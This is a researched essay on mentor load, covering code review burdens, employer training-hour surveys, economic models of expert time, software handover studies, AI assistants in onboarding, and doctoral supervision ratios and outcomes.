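Yet people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than people who didn't. This isn't evidence that the tools make things worse, because people with too much to review have the most reason to try them. One interviewee built his own review agent after realising he could spend eight hours a day on reviews alone. But if the tools saved as much time as users believe, the answers would probably show some sign of it.

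Part of the reason may be that AI comments need checking too. Fifty-four percent of respondents said the AI missed some of the important problems at least half the time, so they still had to look for themselves. Lin and colleagues built a tool for kernel patches that draws its rules from past discussions between developers. It found two new problems during development of a recent kernel version, but its false positive rate was 35 percent, so someone who knows memory management has to separate the real problems from the false ones.

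Another response is to have authors check their own changes, with or without an AI tool, and fix what they find before a colleague sees the work. Newman and colleagues asked which practices respondents had used or seen, and which two had helped most. Checks by the author came first. The last column of the table below, on who does the extra work, is a judgement and does not come from the survey.

| Practice | Had used it or seen it used | Named it among the two most helpful | Who does the extra work |
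|---|---|---|---|
| Author checks her own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% | Author |
| Author explains what the change is for | 36% | 26% | Author |
| Team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% | Mostly experts, in advance |
| Management rewards or encourages review | 27% | 16% | Reviewers |
| Author makes the change ready to merge before asking for review | 41% | 15% | Author |
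| Team blocks changes over a certain size | 18% | 11% | Author |
| Team assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% | Reviewers |
| Team holds training or sessions to share knowledge | 12% | 10% | Mostly experts |

Practices that few teams have tried are bound to get fewer votes. Only 12 percent of respondents had come across training or knowledge-sharing sessions, so it is a good result that 10 percent named them. Meetings and messages about how people should review did worse, since 22 percent had come across them but only 3 percent named them. These are all opinions from one company, and the survey did not measure whether any practice saved time or improved the code.

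When authors check their own work, they save the time of experts, who are scarcer, and this suits a fast-growing team. But these checks are less likely to catch the faults that matter most. The newcomer at the online shop would not learn about the refunds program by rereading her forty lines. It would help more if she explained what the change is for, because the expert could then see at once that she had misunderstood where the prices come from.

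Experts can also stop reading for small faults and concentrate on design and intent, and 71 percent of respondents agreed that their reviewing had shifted that way. More than half had become more selective about what they paid attention to within a change. They rated this about as helpful as setting aside more time for review or reviewing a smaller part of the code.

Leaving style to tools and authors probably saves experts less time than it seems to. In the kernel sample, style was the main subject of only 12 percent of replies, against 40 percent for design. Even if experts never had to deal with style, most of the substantive discussion would remain, and that is the part the fewest people can do. Some interviewees also said that their colleagues now have AI build a design to try it out, without discussing it first. The expert then first sees the design in review, when changing it means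 discarding finished code.

### Reviewing an experiment

Checking a research team's code is only part of checking its research. A software team usually knows what its program should do and can write tests for it, but a research team runs an experiment because it doesn't know the answer, so it can't write a test for whether the answer is right.

Suppose a newcomer trains a program to pick out false statements, and it gets 95 percent of them right. The code runs and passes every test. But the false statements in the data happen to be longer than the true ones, and the program has only learned to measure length. A reviewer who reads only the changed lines will find nothing wrong. To catch the mistake, the reviewer has to look at the statements, think of other ways the program could have reached 95 percent, and ask for a second run in which true and false statements are equally long. A reviewer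 who has seen similar results turn out to be wrong will do this much faster.

A disappointing result needs the same care. If the program does no better than guessing, the idea may be wrong or the newcomer may have trained the program badly, and an expert has to judge which is more likely before the team gives up. Mistakes can also last longer in research. A team may see a bad change to an online shop fail within hours and reverse it, but a wrong finding may stand until someone tries to build on it. Research teams therefore have no quick equivalent of the reversals that He and colleagues counted.

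People don't review all the code in AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines pull requests in public AI research and development projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, though the gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. The review rate fell below 30 percent for contributors whom the study classes as operators of fleets of AI agents. Their work already got less review than average in early 2024, at about 50 percent, before the study could detect any AI use. Someone can also formally review the code without questioning the experiment, and AI agents that run experiments produce more results to question.

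Software developers report spending 6 to 10 hours a week on review, but we can't assume the same for research. A newcomer to research may produce only one result worth checking every two weeks, while a programmer submits a change every day or two. But checking that result can take an expert an afternoon, and she can leave less of the work to an automatic test or a less experienced colleague.

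## How many newcomers can one experienced engineer train at once?

How many newcomers an expert can train depends first on how many hours of help each one needs. In two surveys, American employers of all kinds reported how long their staff had spent training a recent recruit.

### Hours of help for each newcomer

*On-the-Job Training* (Barron, Berger and Black, 1997) compares the results of two employer surveys, from 1982 and 1992. Both asked employers to estimate how many hours supervisors and co-workers had spent away from their usual work to give a recruit individual training or extra supervision during the recruit's first three months. The answers should therefore exclude help that didn't take anyone away from other work.

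| Average per newcomer, first three months | 1982 survey | 1992 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers covered | 1,916 | 1,123 |
| Supervisors' hours | 49.3 | 59.4 |
| Co-workers' hours | 26.3 | 32.8 |
| Both together | 75.6 | 92.2 |
| Both together, per week | 5.8 | 7.1 |

The 1992 employers reported a total of about 150 hours of training per newcomer. This includes formal courses and the time newcomers spent watching other people work, which may not have taken any of those people's time.

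A full-time employee works about 520 hours in three months. At the 1992 average, someone who did all the informal training herself could handle five or six newcomers if she had no other work, but fewer than three if she kept half her time for her own work. At the 1982 average, she could handle almost seven with no other work, or just over three with half her time.

Some newcomers took much more of their supervisors' time than others. Among those in the 1992 survey whose supervisors trained them at all, half took 30 hours or less, but one in ten took at least 160, or about twelve hours a week. Two newcomers at the median would together take less than five hours of a supervisor's week, while two from the top tenth would take more than half of it. A firm that hires hundreds of people can plan with the average, but a mentor with only two newcomers may get two who need far more than that.

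An hour of a supervisor's time may also be worth more than an hour of a co-worker's. Bishop (1994), in *The Impact of Previous Training on Productivity and Wages*, used part of the 1982 survey, covering 659 employers who each described two people hired for the same job. His index of training time assumes that an hour from a supervisor is worth one and a half hours from a co-worker. The index averages 168 hours per newcomer, though its geometric mean, which a few very large values affect less, is 93. Both figures include the newcomers' own hours, so they don't measure expert time alone. If his weighting is right, the 76 hours that supervisors and co-workers gave in 1982 were worth about 100 co-worker hours. The true ratio could be much higher where only one person understands a system.

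None of these figures is specific to engineers. Retailers made up about 31 percent of the workplaces in the 1992 survey, and the 1982 survey deliberately included many low-paid workers. Engineers probably need more help than the average recruit because their jobs take longer to learn. Employers in 1992 said a recruit with the right schooling but no experience of the job would typically need six weeks to become fully trained. A quarter of the jobs took 24 weeks or more, and a tenth took a year or more. Larson's assumption of six to twelve months would put software engineering among the quarter of jobs that take longest to learn.

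If the jobs that take longest to learn also take the most teaching, the same part of the distribution gives a rough range for engineers of 65 to 160 hours of a supervisor's time over three months, or five to twelve hours a week, not counting help from co-workers. Larson's assumed ten hours a week falls within this range, so it looks less extreme here than it does beside the survey averages. However, the range is a guess based on other occupations.

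The surveys have errors in both directions. About a quarter of the newcomers who got help from supervisors or co-workers in 1992 were still getting it after twelve weeks, so a three-month total misses some of their training. But when Barron and colleagues asked employers and workers about the same jobs in a third survey, the employers tended to report more training than the workers did. Both of the main surveys also took place near the low point of a recession, when most of the firms were not growing fast and their experienced staff may have had more time to spare.

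### How long newcomers need help

A mentor who trains newcomers one after another needs to know when she can take on the next. The employers in the surveys used their own definitions of "fully trained", but studies of software teams usually measure output.

In a separate study of eight Microsoft product groups, Rastogi and colleagues compared new hires with the median existing developer on the same product. In one group, new hires made up 49 percent of the developers. The researchers measured output by the number of check-ins (additions to the shared code), lines changed and files changed. For confidentiality, they published only relative times. New hires matched their colleagues on check-ins first, after 32 to 45 percent of the longest ramp-up time in the study, and on files changed last, after 68 to 100 percent.

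If the longest ramp-up took twelve months, new hires would make as many check-ins as their colleagues after four to five months, but would need eight to twelve months to work across as many files. A manager who looked only at check-ins might give the mentor another newcomer before the first was halfway through the ramp-up.

Prior experience didn't help new hires get up to speed faster. Developers hired at middle and senior level took about 22 percent longer than entry-level hires to match their colleagues in the number of files changed, and about 20 percent longer to make their first check-in. They may have had harder assignments or more duties besides coding. Still, a manager can't assume that experienced recruits will need a mentor for less time.

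The choice of measure can matter even more. On three small and medium-sized software projects, the number of tasks developers finished each month levelled off within a few months after they joined, while on a large project this took up to a year. But output adjusted for task difficulty was still rising after three years. Developers also moved gradually towards tasks that mattered more to customers and to the rest of the system. A newcomer who finishes as many tasks as her colleagues may therefore still need an expert's help with harder ones.

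The expert does not have to provide all the help. Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 411 developers who had joined Microsoft six to thirteen months earlier. In most product groups, respondents said having a mentor shortened their ramp-up, and some without a mentor said they lost a lot of time. But in written comments, respondents said the most helpful people were colleagues who had recently ramped up themselves.

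Recent recruits could do some of the mentoring. Many of the delays respondents described came from getting access to systems, setting up machines and dealing with missing or outdated documents. Someone who solved these problems last year may explain them better than an expert who solved them ten years ago. The expert can then keep her time for questions about design, which a recent recruit usually can't answer. However, a team that has just doubled may have few recent recruits who are already productive.

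Rastogi and colleagues found in their 2017 study that new hires who had been interns at the company, or who worked near the core development team, also did better at first. The advantage shrank over time but didn't disappear. Former interns arrive partly trained, though an expert presumably spent time training them during the internship.

### A model of the expert's time

In 2000, Luis Garicano set out a simple economic model of how many people one expert can support. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) surveys the research that followed. In the model, knowledge is the ability to solve problems at work. Workers solve the routine problems and take the rest to an expert, who can reuse her knowledge but has limited hours.

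Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and can't solve a share q of them. The expert spends h days on each question. A group of n workers then brings her n × q questions a day, which take n × q × h days to answer. She has one day of work to give each day, so she reaches her limit when n × q × h = 1, or:

n = 1 / (h × q)

If a question takes an experienced engineer half a day to answer (h = 0.5) and newcomers can't solve 40 percent of their problems (q = 0.4), she can support five newcomers. Once they have learned enough that q falls to 0.2, she can support ten.

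These values are invented, but the training surveys provide a rough check. The first example assumes that one newcomer takes 20 percent of an expert's time (h × q). In the 1992 survey, supervisors and co-workers together gave 92 of a possible 520 hours, or about 18 percent.

The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that the expert spends all her time helping newcomers and that questions arrive evenly. If she keeps half her week for her own work, the limits fall from five and ten newcomers to two and a half and five. Five newcomers who together bring two half-day questions a day fill the expert's time exactly. On a day when they bring three, one newcomer has to wait, and the expert can't catch up until a day when they bring fewer than two. A team that doesn't want newcomers to sit idle has to stay below the limit.

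The number of newcomers an expert can train also depends on when they arrive. Two recent arrivals with q = 0.4 and three who arrived earlier, with q = 0.2, take up 70 percent of the expert's time. If all five had joined in the same week, they would have taken up all of it. A team can therefore train more people with the same experts if it spreads its hiring over the year instead of hiring everyone at once.

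In Garicano's model, nobody tries to turn workers into experts, because giving directions takes fewer resources than educating everyone. Workers learn the routine tasks and keep asking about the rest. A mentor, by contrast, wants her newcomers to need her less, which may mean spending longer on each answer now.

For example, an expert who gives brief answers might spend a quarter of a day on each. If her newcomers learn nothing from them and q stays at 0.4, she can support ten people, but they will keep needing her help. If she explains her reasoning, each answer takes half a day and she can support only five people at first. If the explanations bring q down to 0.1, she can then support twenty. An expert with too many newcomers will be tempted to give brief answers, but these keep her busy for longer. They may still be the right choice if the project is due in a month.

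Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg cite evidence from American law firms that more knowledgeable managers lead larger teams, as the theory predicts. This supports the idea that teams exist partly to make use of experts' scarce time. The evidence doesn't measure h and q for a software team or how quickly teaching reduces them.

### When several developers take over one person's code

The most direct evidence on mentor load in software comes from the communications company Avaya. Mockus (2009), in *Succession*, studied what happens when some developers stop working on code and others take it over, particularly when the company moves the work abroad. He calls the person who hands over the code the mentor and the person who receives it the follower, but he notes that the two need not communicate at all.

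Mockus inferred who mentored whom from the code's change history. In the version of his method that worked best, a developer is a follower's likely mentor if she changed many of the same files before the follower did and the two of them made a large share of all changes to those files.

Mockus tested the method on ten followers whose real mentors he had identified through interviews. Each follower had between 127 and 177 possible mentors. The method ranked the real mentor first for two followers, in the top ten for another five, and between 20th and 24th for the remaining three. This is much better than chance, but the first choice was wrong for eight of the ten. The main analysis may be more accurate, because Mockus looked for pairs with an especially clear pattern of succession. Even so, many of the mentors it identified may only be people who worked on the code earlier.

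The main analysis covers 1,012 pairs of mentors and followers. Mockus measured productivity as the number of separate changes a developer made per month, and divided each follower's productivity by the mentor's. He then estimated how the log of this ratio varied with the log of the number of followers per mentor, controlling for the date, product size, the mentor's expertise and whether the work had moved abroad. The coefficient on the log number of followers was −0.53.

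The coefficient means that a follower's relative productivity is proportional to N^(−0.53), where N is the number of people following the same mentor. The followers' combined productivity is therefore proportional to N × N^(−0.53), or N^0.47. The table shows the results if everything else stays the same, including the mentor's own productivity. One unit is the output of a mentor's only follower.

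| Followers per mentor | Output of each follower | Combined output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 1.92 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 2.66 |

Four followers together produce about 1.9 times as much as one. Each additional follower increases the total, but the fourth adds only about a quarter as much as the first.

This decline is steeper than Garicano's formula implies. If each newcomer takes 20 percent of an expert's time, up to five newcomers should each do as well as one would alone, and performance should fall only when a sixth joins. In Mockus's data, followers already do worse when there are two of them. Time spent waiting for the expert could explain part of the difference, as could the effort an expert needs to keep several people's work in mind.

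But the coefficient may not reflect mentoring. Mockus observed mentors with different numbers of followers and did not assign those numbers. Suppose a mentor's old code needs twenty changes a month, no matter how many people look after it. One follower would make all twenty, and four would make five each. The coefficient would then be −1, even if every follower had excellent help. If work were unlimited and followers didn't compete for the mentor's attention, the coefficient would be 0. The estimate of −0.53 is about halfway between these values, so a partly fixed amount of work could produce it without any shortage of mentoring.

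Another possible cause is the mentor's own productivity. The method will probably assign more followers to a developer who makes an exceptional number of changes, because she has worked on many files. Her followers will also look unproductive, because Mockus divides their output by hers. Mentors with many followers could therefore have low ratios even if the number of followers made no difference.

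The other estimates suggest that moving work abroad and product size matter about as much as the number of followers per mentor. Moving work abroad was associated with roughly a halving of the followers' relative productivity, about the same drop as going from one follower to three. On the largest products, their relative productivity was less than a third of what it was on the smallest. Mockus expected handovers to become more effective as the company gained experience of moving work abroad, but he found no clear trend over time.

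*Transfer of Code Ownership, Implicit Teams, and Organizational Tomography*, another talk by Mockus, gives the average ratios. Trainees at the same site as their mentor made 24 to 43 percent as many changes per month as the mentor, depending on the site. When the mentor was elsewhere, they made 11 to 29 percent as many. Some of these averages come from very few pairs (one from only six), and Mockus again inferred the pairs from code. Larson's guess that a newcomer produces a third as much as a trained engineer is within the same-site range.

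Mockus's result gives good reason to doubt that a mentor with four newcomers will get four times the output of a mentor with one. But it is too uncertain to use as a formula for choosing the best number of newcomers, especially since it doesn't show how much of her own work the mentor lost.

### What companies do

Companies set this number by rule of thumb. Larson treats two newcomers per trained engineer as close to a worst case. Many firms assign each new hire a "buddy" to answer everyday questions, and a buddy usually has one newcomer at a time. Buddies don't have to be experts, so a firm can have enough of them but too few people who can judge a design.

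Other firms pool the early training. *Engineering onboarding programs* describes the six-week bootcamp that Facebook ran for every new engineer and engineering manager. Newcomers fixed bugs in the company's real software while deciding which team to join. Engineers assigned to the bootcamp reviewed the newcomers' code and held office hours for questions.

A bootcamp probably lets each expert support more people, because the same questions come up with every intake and the answers get quicker with practice, which lowers h in Garicano's terms. But a bootcamp mainly teaches what all teams have in common, so newcomers still have to learn their own team's code from the people who wrote it. If a company sends ten bootcamp graduates to a team with two experts, those experts will still have too many people to train.

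At the other extreme, a surprisingly large number of start-ups do little more than hand over a laptop and point out colleagues who can help, according to *Engineering onboarding programs*. It describes a newcomer who needed an environment for testing code. The only engineer who knew how to set one up had recently quit, so the newcomer took over another former employee's environment. Companies like this don't officially assign mentoring work, but helpful colleagues may still be doing a lot of it.

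A company that has used the same ratio of newcomers to mentors for years has shown that its staff can tolerate it. To find out whether a different ratio would work better, the company would have to vary the number of newcomers per mentor, ideally at random, and record the output of both the mentors and the newcomers.

### Can AI assistants take over some of the mentoring?

AI assistants can now answer many of the questions that newcomers used to take to a colleague. In Garicano's model, this lowers q, the share of problems that reach the expert, so she can support more newcomers. How many more depends on which questions the assistant answers.

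For the newcomers who can't solve 40 percent of their problems, suppose half the questions are easy and take the expert 0.2 days each, while the other half are hard and take 0.8 days. The average is still half a day. If the assistant answers all the easy questions, the expert gets half as many questions but saves only a fifth of her time, because the remaining ones take 0.8 days each. The number of newcomers she can support rises from five to 1 / (0.8 × 0.2), or about six, rather than doubling to ten.

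The limited evidence on how newcomers use these assistants fits this pattern. In *From Junior to Senior*, Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) studied ten junior engineers with no more than a year of full-time experience and ten senior engineers with at least five. The juniors valued AI for basic questions but still relied on talking to people to understand the context of their work. That context includes why a program is designed the way it is, which may not be written down where an assistant can find it.

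The researchers also gave the juniors half an hour to debug an application with Cursor, an AI tool that can edit code by itself. They hid the application's error messages to imitate faults that are hard to see. On unfamiliar tasks, juniors often relied too heavily on the AI or tried to correct its mistakes without really understanding what was wrong. Seniors used it more selectively, for ideas or low-level work. Both groups worried about losing skills and not understanding their code.

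Feng and colleagues recruited these engineers through LinkedIn and personal referrals to collect detailed accounts rather than averages, so we can't use their study to estimate how many hours of mentoring AI saves. One of the study's recommendations is that juniors record and justify their most important prompts, and that a senior engineer review these along with the code. This might help the mentor see where a newcomer's reasoning went wrong, which is often hard to tell from finished code. But it would take more of the mentor's time and add to a review load that AI has already increased.

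DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, makes much larger claims. Its *AI cuts developer onboarding time in half* analyzed six multinational companies and reports that new engineers who used AI every day reached their tenth pull request in 49 days, compared with 91 days for those who didn't use AI. DX's *Developer ramp-up time continues to accelerate with AI* (2026) adds a random sample of 400 companies and reports that the time for daily users fell further between October 2025 and February 2026.

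The engineers in the first comparison were not randomly assigned to use AI. Daily users may have joined teams with newer code, simpler tasks or better documentation, any of which would help them reach ten pull requests sooner. New hires who are already confident programmers may also adopt the tools sooner.

A bigger problem is that the time to a tenth pull request measures speed, not ramp-up. Cutting it from 91 days to 49 means producing pull requests almost twice as fast. At the software firm that He and colleagues studied, the average rate for all active developers roughly doubled as AI use spread. If trained colleagues have sped up by the same factor, a newcomer who reaches her tenth pull request in half the time is no closer to matching them. Early output was a poor guide to ramp-up even before AI tools. At Microsoft, Rastogi and colleagues found little or no relation between how soon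 new hires made their first check-in and how quickly they ramped up afterwards. In most product groups, an earlier first check-in was weakly associated with a slower ramp-up.

Faster pull requests could still mean that newcomers interrupt their colleagues less, but DX's measure doesn't show whether they do. A company could find out by comparing how many hours experts spend helping newcomers who use AI with the hours they spend helping those who don't, and by checking later which group can handle unfamiliar problems alone.

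Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, writing before AI assistants existed, argue that better communication technology lets each expert direct more workers who know little, and makes the workers' own knowledge less valuable. AI assistants could have a similar effect if a firm finds that newcomers can produce acceptable code without understanding it. The firm would save mentoring time for a while but have fewer people able to teach the next group.

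Newcomers may also ask for less help than they need, as many of the weaker recruits did in the sales-centre experiment. An assistant that always has an answer makes it easier for a struggling newcomer to avoid her mentor. A mentor who waits for questions may not learn of the trouble until she reviews the finished code, so a regular meeting may be worth keeping even when the newcomer says she has no questions.

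## How many students can one academic supervisor guide?

University professors often supervise six or more doctoral students at once, while Larson considers two newcomers close to a worst case for an engineer. Professors can manage more partly because other people in the lab do much of the teaching, and partly because each student needs far fewer hours from the professor than Larson's newcomers need from an engineer.

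### How a lab divides supervision

Suppose a new doctoral student joins a biology lab. An older student shows her how to use the equipment. A postdoc, who has finished a doctorate and works there on a temporary contract, helps her plan her first experiments, looks at the results every few days and reads the first draft of her paper. The head of the lab chose her general research question before she arrived, hears about her progress every week or two, and decides whether the results are convincing enough to publish. The university lists the head as her supervisor, although the postdoc may spend more time with her.

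*A simple, generalizable method for measuring individual research productivity* includes a model of a research department in which each subgroup has a leader, two mid-rank researchers, four postdocs and six doctoral students. The leader nominally has six students, but the other six trained researchers can help teach them, so the subgroup has fewer than one student per trained researcher, counting the leader. Some real labs have similar ratios. The British biology groups in Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), *Research groups*, averaged 3.0 doctoral students, 2.1 postdocs and one head, or about one student per trained researcher.

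The number of students per professor therefore overstates the professor's mentoring load and leaves out the time everyone else spends mentoring. Seven people do the training in the model department, so it doesn't show that one expert can train six newcomers. The ratio also leaves out the time the head spends guiding postdocs, who may be newcomers if they come from another field.

In its *UK Research Supervision Survey 2024*, the UK Council for Graduate Education calls such helpers, typically early-career researchers, technicians and professional staff, "hidden supervisors" and asks universities to consider acknowledging them. Supervisors in focus groups run by RSVP, a British research project on supervision, valued dividing the work within teams but also described conflicting opinions and poor communication.

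### Hours and official limits

Supervisors in the UK's national survey reported spending an average of 62 hours a year on each doctoral student, while a typical university workload model allowed 42, according to Clegg, Quinlan and Palmer's *Research supervision in the context of REF*. The survey had 5,174 usable responses from 141 institutions (Gower, Clegg and Cleaver, *UK Research Supervision Survey 2024 Report*). Reported hours were similar in an earlier round, at about 60 a year for the main supervisor and 25 for a second one, according to Times Higher Education's *PhD supervision ‘undervalued’ by UK universities*.

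Sixty-two hours a year per student is little more than an hour a week. By comparison, the American employers that Barron and colleagues studied reported 92 hours of help for a recruit in the first three months alone. Six students would take 372 hours of a supervisor's year, or about a fifth of her time if she works 1,800 hours. If hours were the only limit and she kept half her time for other work, she could supervise fourteen students.

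These hours are supervisors' own estimates, averaged over all subjects and all years of the degree. Students report less contact. Nature (2025) surveyed more than 3,700 doctoral students worldwide, and about half said their supervisors spent less than an hour a week with them. In the UK, 61 percent said this. Part of the difference may be time that students don't see, such as reading drafts.

About 69 percent of students who got less than an hour a week with their supervisor were at least moderately satisfied with their doctorate, compared with about 82 percent of those who got more. More time might not have made them happier, though, since supervisors may prefer to spend time with students whose work is going well. Lab size also seems to affect contact. preLights, a site that summarises new biology research, describes a study of graduate students in which mentors and students tended to meet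 less often in both very small and large labs.

Most universities that publish a limit set it far below fourteen. Taylor's *Managing Supervisory Loads by Centrally Limiting Student Numbers* found 70 British institutions with public limits. About two-thirds set the limit at six students or fewer, and only a tenth allowed more than eight. The University of Southampton's *Supervisory Loading* allows a supervisor the equivalent of six full-time students and no more than ten people in total, with exemptions possible. The University of Cambridge's chemistry department normally allows eight, according to *Degree Committee policy research student supervisor ratios*, but accepts much larger groups where the lab and department provide enough support. Imperial College London's *Eligibility for research degree supervision* sets no limit but suggests that few academics would have more than six students.

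Universities also count students differently. The University of Leicester normally counts a student as half a student for the second supervisor. The University of Leeds' *Guidelines for supervisors re PGR supervision numbers* (2010), which covers one faculty, counts every student in full and sets a maximum of eight.

The limits appear to come from multiplying a yearly intake of two students by a number of years. Imperial's limit of six is perhaps two students for each year of the degree, and the Leeds faculty's limit of eight is up to two a year for four years. Leeds explains that training students well takes considerable time and effort and that no supervisor should be overloaded. This is sensible, but the choice of two a year is a rule of thumb, not based on measured hours or results. Many supervisors may not know of any limit, since only 30 percent of those in the 2024 survey said their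 institution had a policy on maximum numbers.

### Group size and output

Cook and colleagues used published papers to look for an effect of group size. They emailed 2,849 heads of biology groups at British universities to ask how many people were in each group, and counted the papers that carried the head's name over the previous five years. They used data from the 398 heads, about one in seven, who replied and had been at the same university for all five years. The average group had 7.3 people, including the head, and published 22 papers in that time.

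Larger groups published more, but not in proportion to their size. On a logarithmic scale the slope was 0.57, so a group twice as large published about 48 percent more papers (2^0.57 ≈ 1.48). This looks like crowding, as if each extra person got less help or got in the way. But when Cook and colleagues fitted the original numbers instead of their logarithms, a straight line worked about as well as a curve:

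papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × (people in the group besides the head)

| People besides the head | Papers in five years | Papers per person, including the head |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.9 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 19.6 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 29.1 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 48.1 | 2.3 |

Papers per person fall by half between the top and bottom of the table, yet the twentieth person adds as many papers as the first. Cook and colleagues conclude that large groups are no less efficient. The head accounts for about ten papers, and in a larger group those ten are spread over more people. (This can't explain the similar curve that Mockus found among developers who took over a colleague's code, because he left the mentor's own output out of the total.)

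Members' contributions varied widely around the average of 1.9 papers. Each postdoc added 3.48 papers over five years, each doctoral student 1.53, and each other researcher, usually a research assistant, 1.98. Technicians made no detectable difference. Larger groups did hardly any better on citations or journal standing.

The head's ten papers are probably an overestimate. Cook and colleagues searched for papers by the head's name, and the average paper had 9.3 authors, so some were collaborations in which the head's own group did little. The head was first or last author, the usual positions for whoever led the work, on only about half of them. The study also counted group members on a single day but papers over five years, so a group that had just lost four postdocs would look small and very productive. Errors like this flatten the line relating papers to group size, which overstates the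 head's contribution and understates that of the other members. Group size also explained less than a fifth of the variation in papers.

Cook and colleagues recommend funding more group heads, each with a small group, unless other members cost less than a fifth as much as a head. They admit that appointing more heads would probably lower the average quality of heads. Their advice suits a funder with years to plan. When work is urgent, the number of people able to lead a group is more or less fixed at first, so how much each added member produces under an existing head matters more, and the study's findings on that are encouraging.

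However, the total number of papers doesn't show how much help each student got. In an invented example, a lab head has 300 hours a year for supervision. With four students, each gets 75 hours and produces 0.4 papers a year, for a total of 1.6. With ten students, each gets 30 hours and produces 0.25, for a total of 2.5. The larger lab publishes over 50 percent more papers, but each student gets 60 percent less of the head's time. The straight line suggests that output per student in British biology fell less than in this example. But a student who runs experiments that somebody else designed can publish just as much and learn less.

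### What becomes of the students

Students' later careers may be a better sign of what they learned. *The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) followed 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960 and counted how many students each went on to train. Mathematicians who trained more students also tended to publish more. The researchers then compared the student counts with what they would expect if mathematicians who graduated in the same year had swapped supervisors at random.

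Mathematicians whose supervisors trained fewer than three students in a whole career went on to train 37 percent more students than expected. When a supervisor trained ten or more, students from the first third of the supervisor's career went on to train 29 percent more students than expected, and those from the last third trained 31 percent fewer.

Career totals are weak evidence of mentor load, because a mathematician who trains ten students over forty years may never have more than one or two at a time. The 37 percent is therefore also weak evidence for the benefit of undivided attention. The contrast between early and late students is more informative because it compares the same kind of supervisor at different times. A supervisor's reputation presumably grows over a career, so if reputation were what helped students, the late ones should have done better. Malmgren and colleagues suggest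 that supervisors may have devoted less to each student as their careers went on, and also that ambitious students may have sought out these supervisors early and less ambitious ones late. The data fit both explanations.

*Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring mentor load. It covers mentees in chemistry, physics and neuroscience, mostly doctoral students and postdocs. An earlier version, *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022), explains the method in detail. A mentee's group size is the number of people who finished training with the same mentor within five years before or after her own graduation. A size of ten therefore means that about one person finished each year, with perhaps four in training at once. Large groups are the top quarter by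 size for the year the mentee graduated, and small groups are the bottom quarter.

The study's main outcome is "survival" in academia, defined as training at least one mentee of one's own within 25 years. In physics in 1990, 61 percent of mentees from small groups survived, compared with 33 percent from large groups, according to Physics World's *Early-career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave academia*. In the study's earlier version, survival across the three fields was 30 to 40 percent lower for mentees from large groups in the 1990s. In the published version, it was 38 to 48 percent lower between the 1980s and 1995, according to Slashdot's *Study Reveals Lab Size Impacts PhD Students' Academic Careers*.

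People who leave academia may still have learned a lot. A chemist who goes on to run research at a drug company counts as a dropout, and so does a physicist who publishes for decades without supervising anyone. Xing and colleagues got similar results when they defined survival as still publishing ten years after graduation, a definition that counts the physicist as a survivor but still leaves out the chemist.

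Of the students who stayed, those from large groups trained more people, received more citations each year and appeared more often among the most-cited scientists. Selection could explain some of this difference, because only 33 percent stayed from large groups, compared with 61 percent from small ones. If the strongest students stay in both cases, those from large groups would do better on average even if both groups had taught equally well.

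Filtering can't explain everything, though. In chemistry and physics, but not in neuroscience, mentees from large groups who graduated between 1990 and 1995 were more likely to train more than five people of their own, even when dropouts are counted. Large groups in those two fields must have offered some mentees something extra, or attracted more people who wanted to run a large group themselves.

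### Attention, selection or prestige

Xing and colleagues think that mentees in large groups leave more often because they have to compete for the mentor's time. To test other explanations, they compared mentees who had similar early publication records and whose mentors were similar in publications, citations and career stage. Training in a large group was still the most significant predictor of leaving. They also found the pattern at institutions of different prestige, so it probably isn't limited to famous universities.

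Selection is much harder to rule out. The records don't show how able the students were when they arrived or what careers they wanted. A large lab with good industrial contacts may attract people who never meant to stay in academia, and a lab that needs many people may accept weaker applicants. Matching students on their early publications doesn't solve this, because good supervision would have improved those publications too.

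The best evidence about mentors' attention is the number of papers that mentees wrote with them during training. In large groups, mentees who stayed in academia had written more of these papers than those who left. In small groups there was no noticeable difference. This pattern would fit mentors with many students giving most of their time to a few of them. But mentors have good reason to write papers with students who are already doing well, and the study has no data on the hours anyone spent. Mentees of mentors who published a lot were also more likely to leave, which fits a shortage of time but could have other causes.

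The database lists only formal mentors, so a student whom the professor neglected looks the same in it as one who saw a good postdoc every day. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) studied 18,856 researchers who had trained both as graduate students and as postdocs. For people like these, a career 25 years on depends on later mentors as well as the first supervisor.

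The link between large groups and leaving academia looks solid. Lack of attention is a plausible cause, but nobody has shown this directly. If it is the cause, a large group with enough mentors should avoid most of the harm. NERDS, a Copenhagen research group that has included one of the study's co-authors, describes itself as fairly big but with several mentors who are not too busy.

### What supervising does to the supervisor's own output

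The closest thing to an experiment on supervisors comes from American mathematics. China's opening in 1978 brought Chinese students to American universities, and many worked with professors of Chinese heritage. Borjas, Doran and Shen (2018), in *Ethnic Complementarities after the Opening of China*, used this sudden change to estimate how students affect their supervisors' output. Chinese-American supervisors began to publish more, both with co-authors and alone. Comparable supervisors without Chinese heritage ended up with fewer students from outside China and published fewer papers.

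The supervisors' solo papers are the most interesting part of the result, because students can't have written any of them. If supervising had taken up much of these professors' research time, those papers would probably have become rarer. An earlier version by Borjas and colleagues reports that the students published about as much as their American classmates, and that their work was of similar quality, so they weren't exceptional.

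This is almost the opposite of what happened at the retailer that Emanuel and colleagues studied, where experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat near their teammates. A doctoral student usually works on a problem close to her supervisor's research, so discussing the student's work can give the supervisor an idea for a paper. A new engineer's question about how the checkout code works is less likely to help the colleague who answers it. But China's opening may have helped Chinese-American mathematicians in other ways, such as by putting them in touch with colleagues in China. Other supervisors lost students and published less, so the results don't show that mathematics departments as a whole gained.

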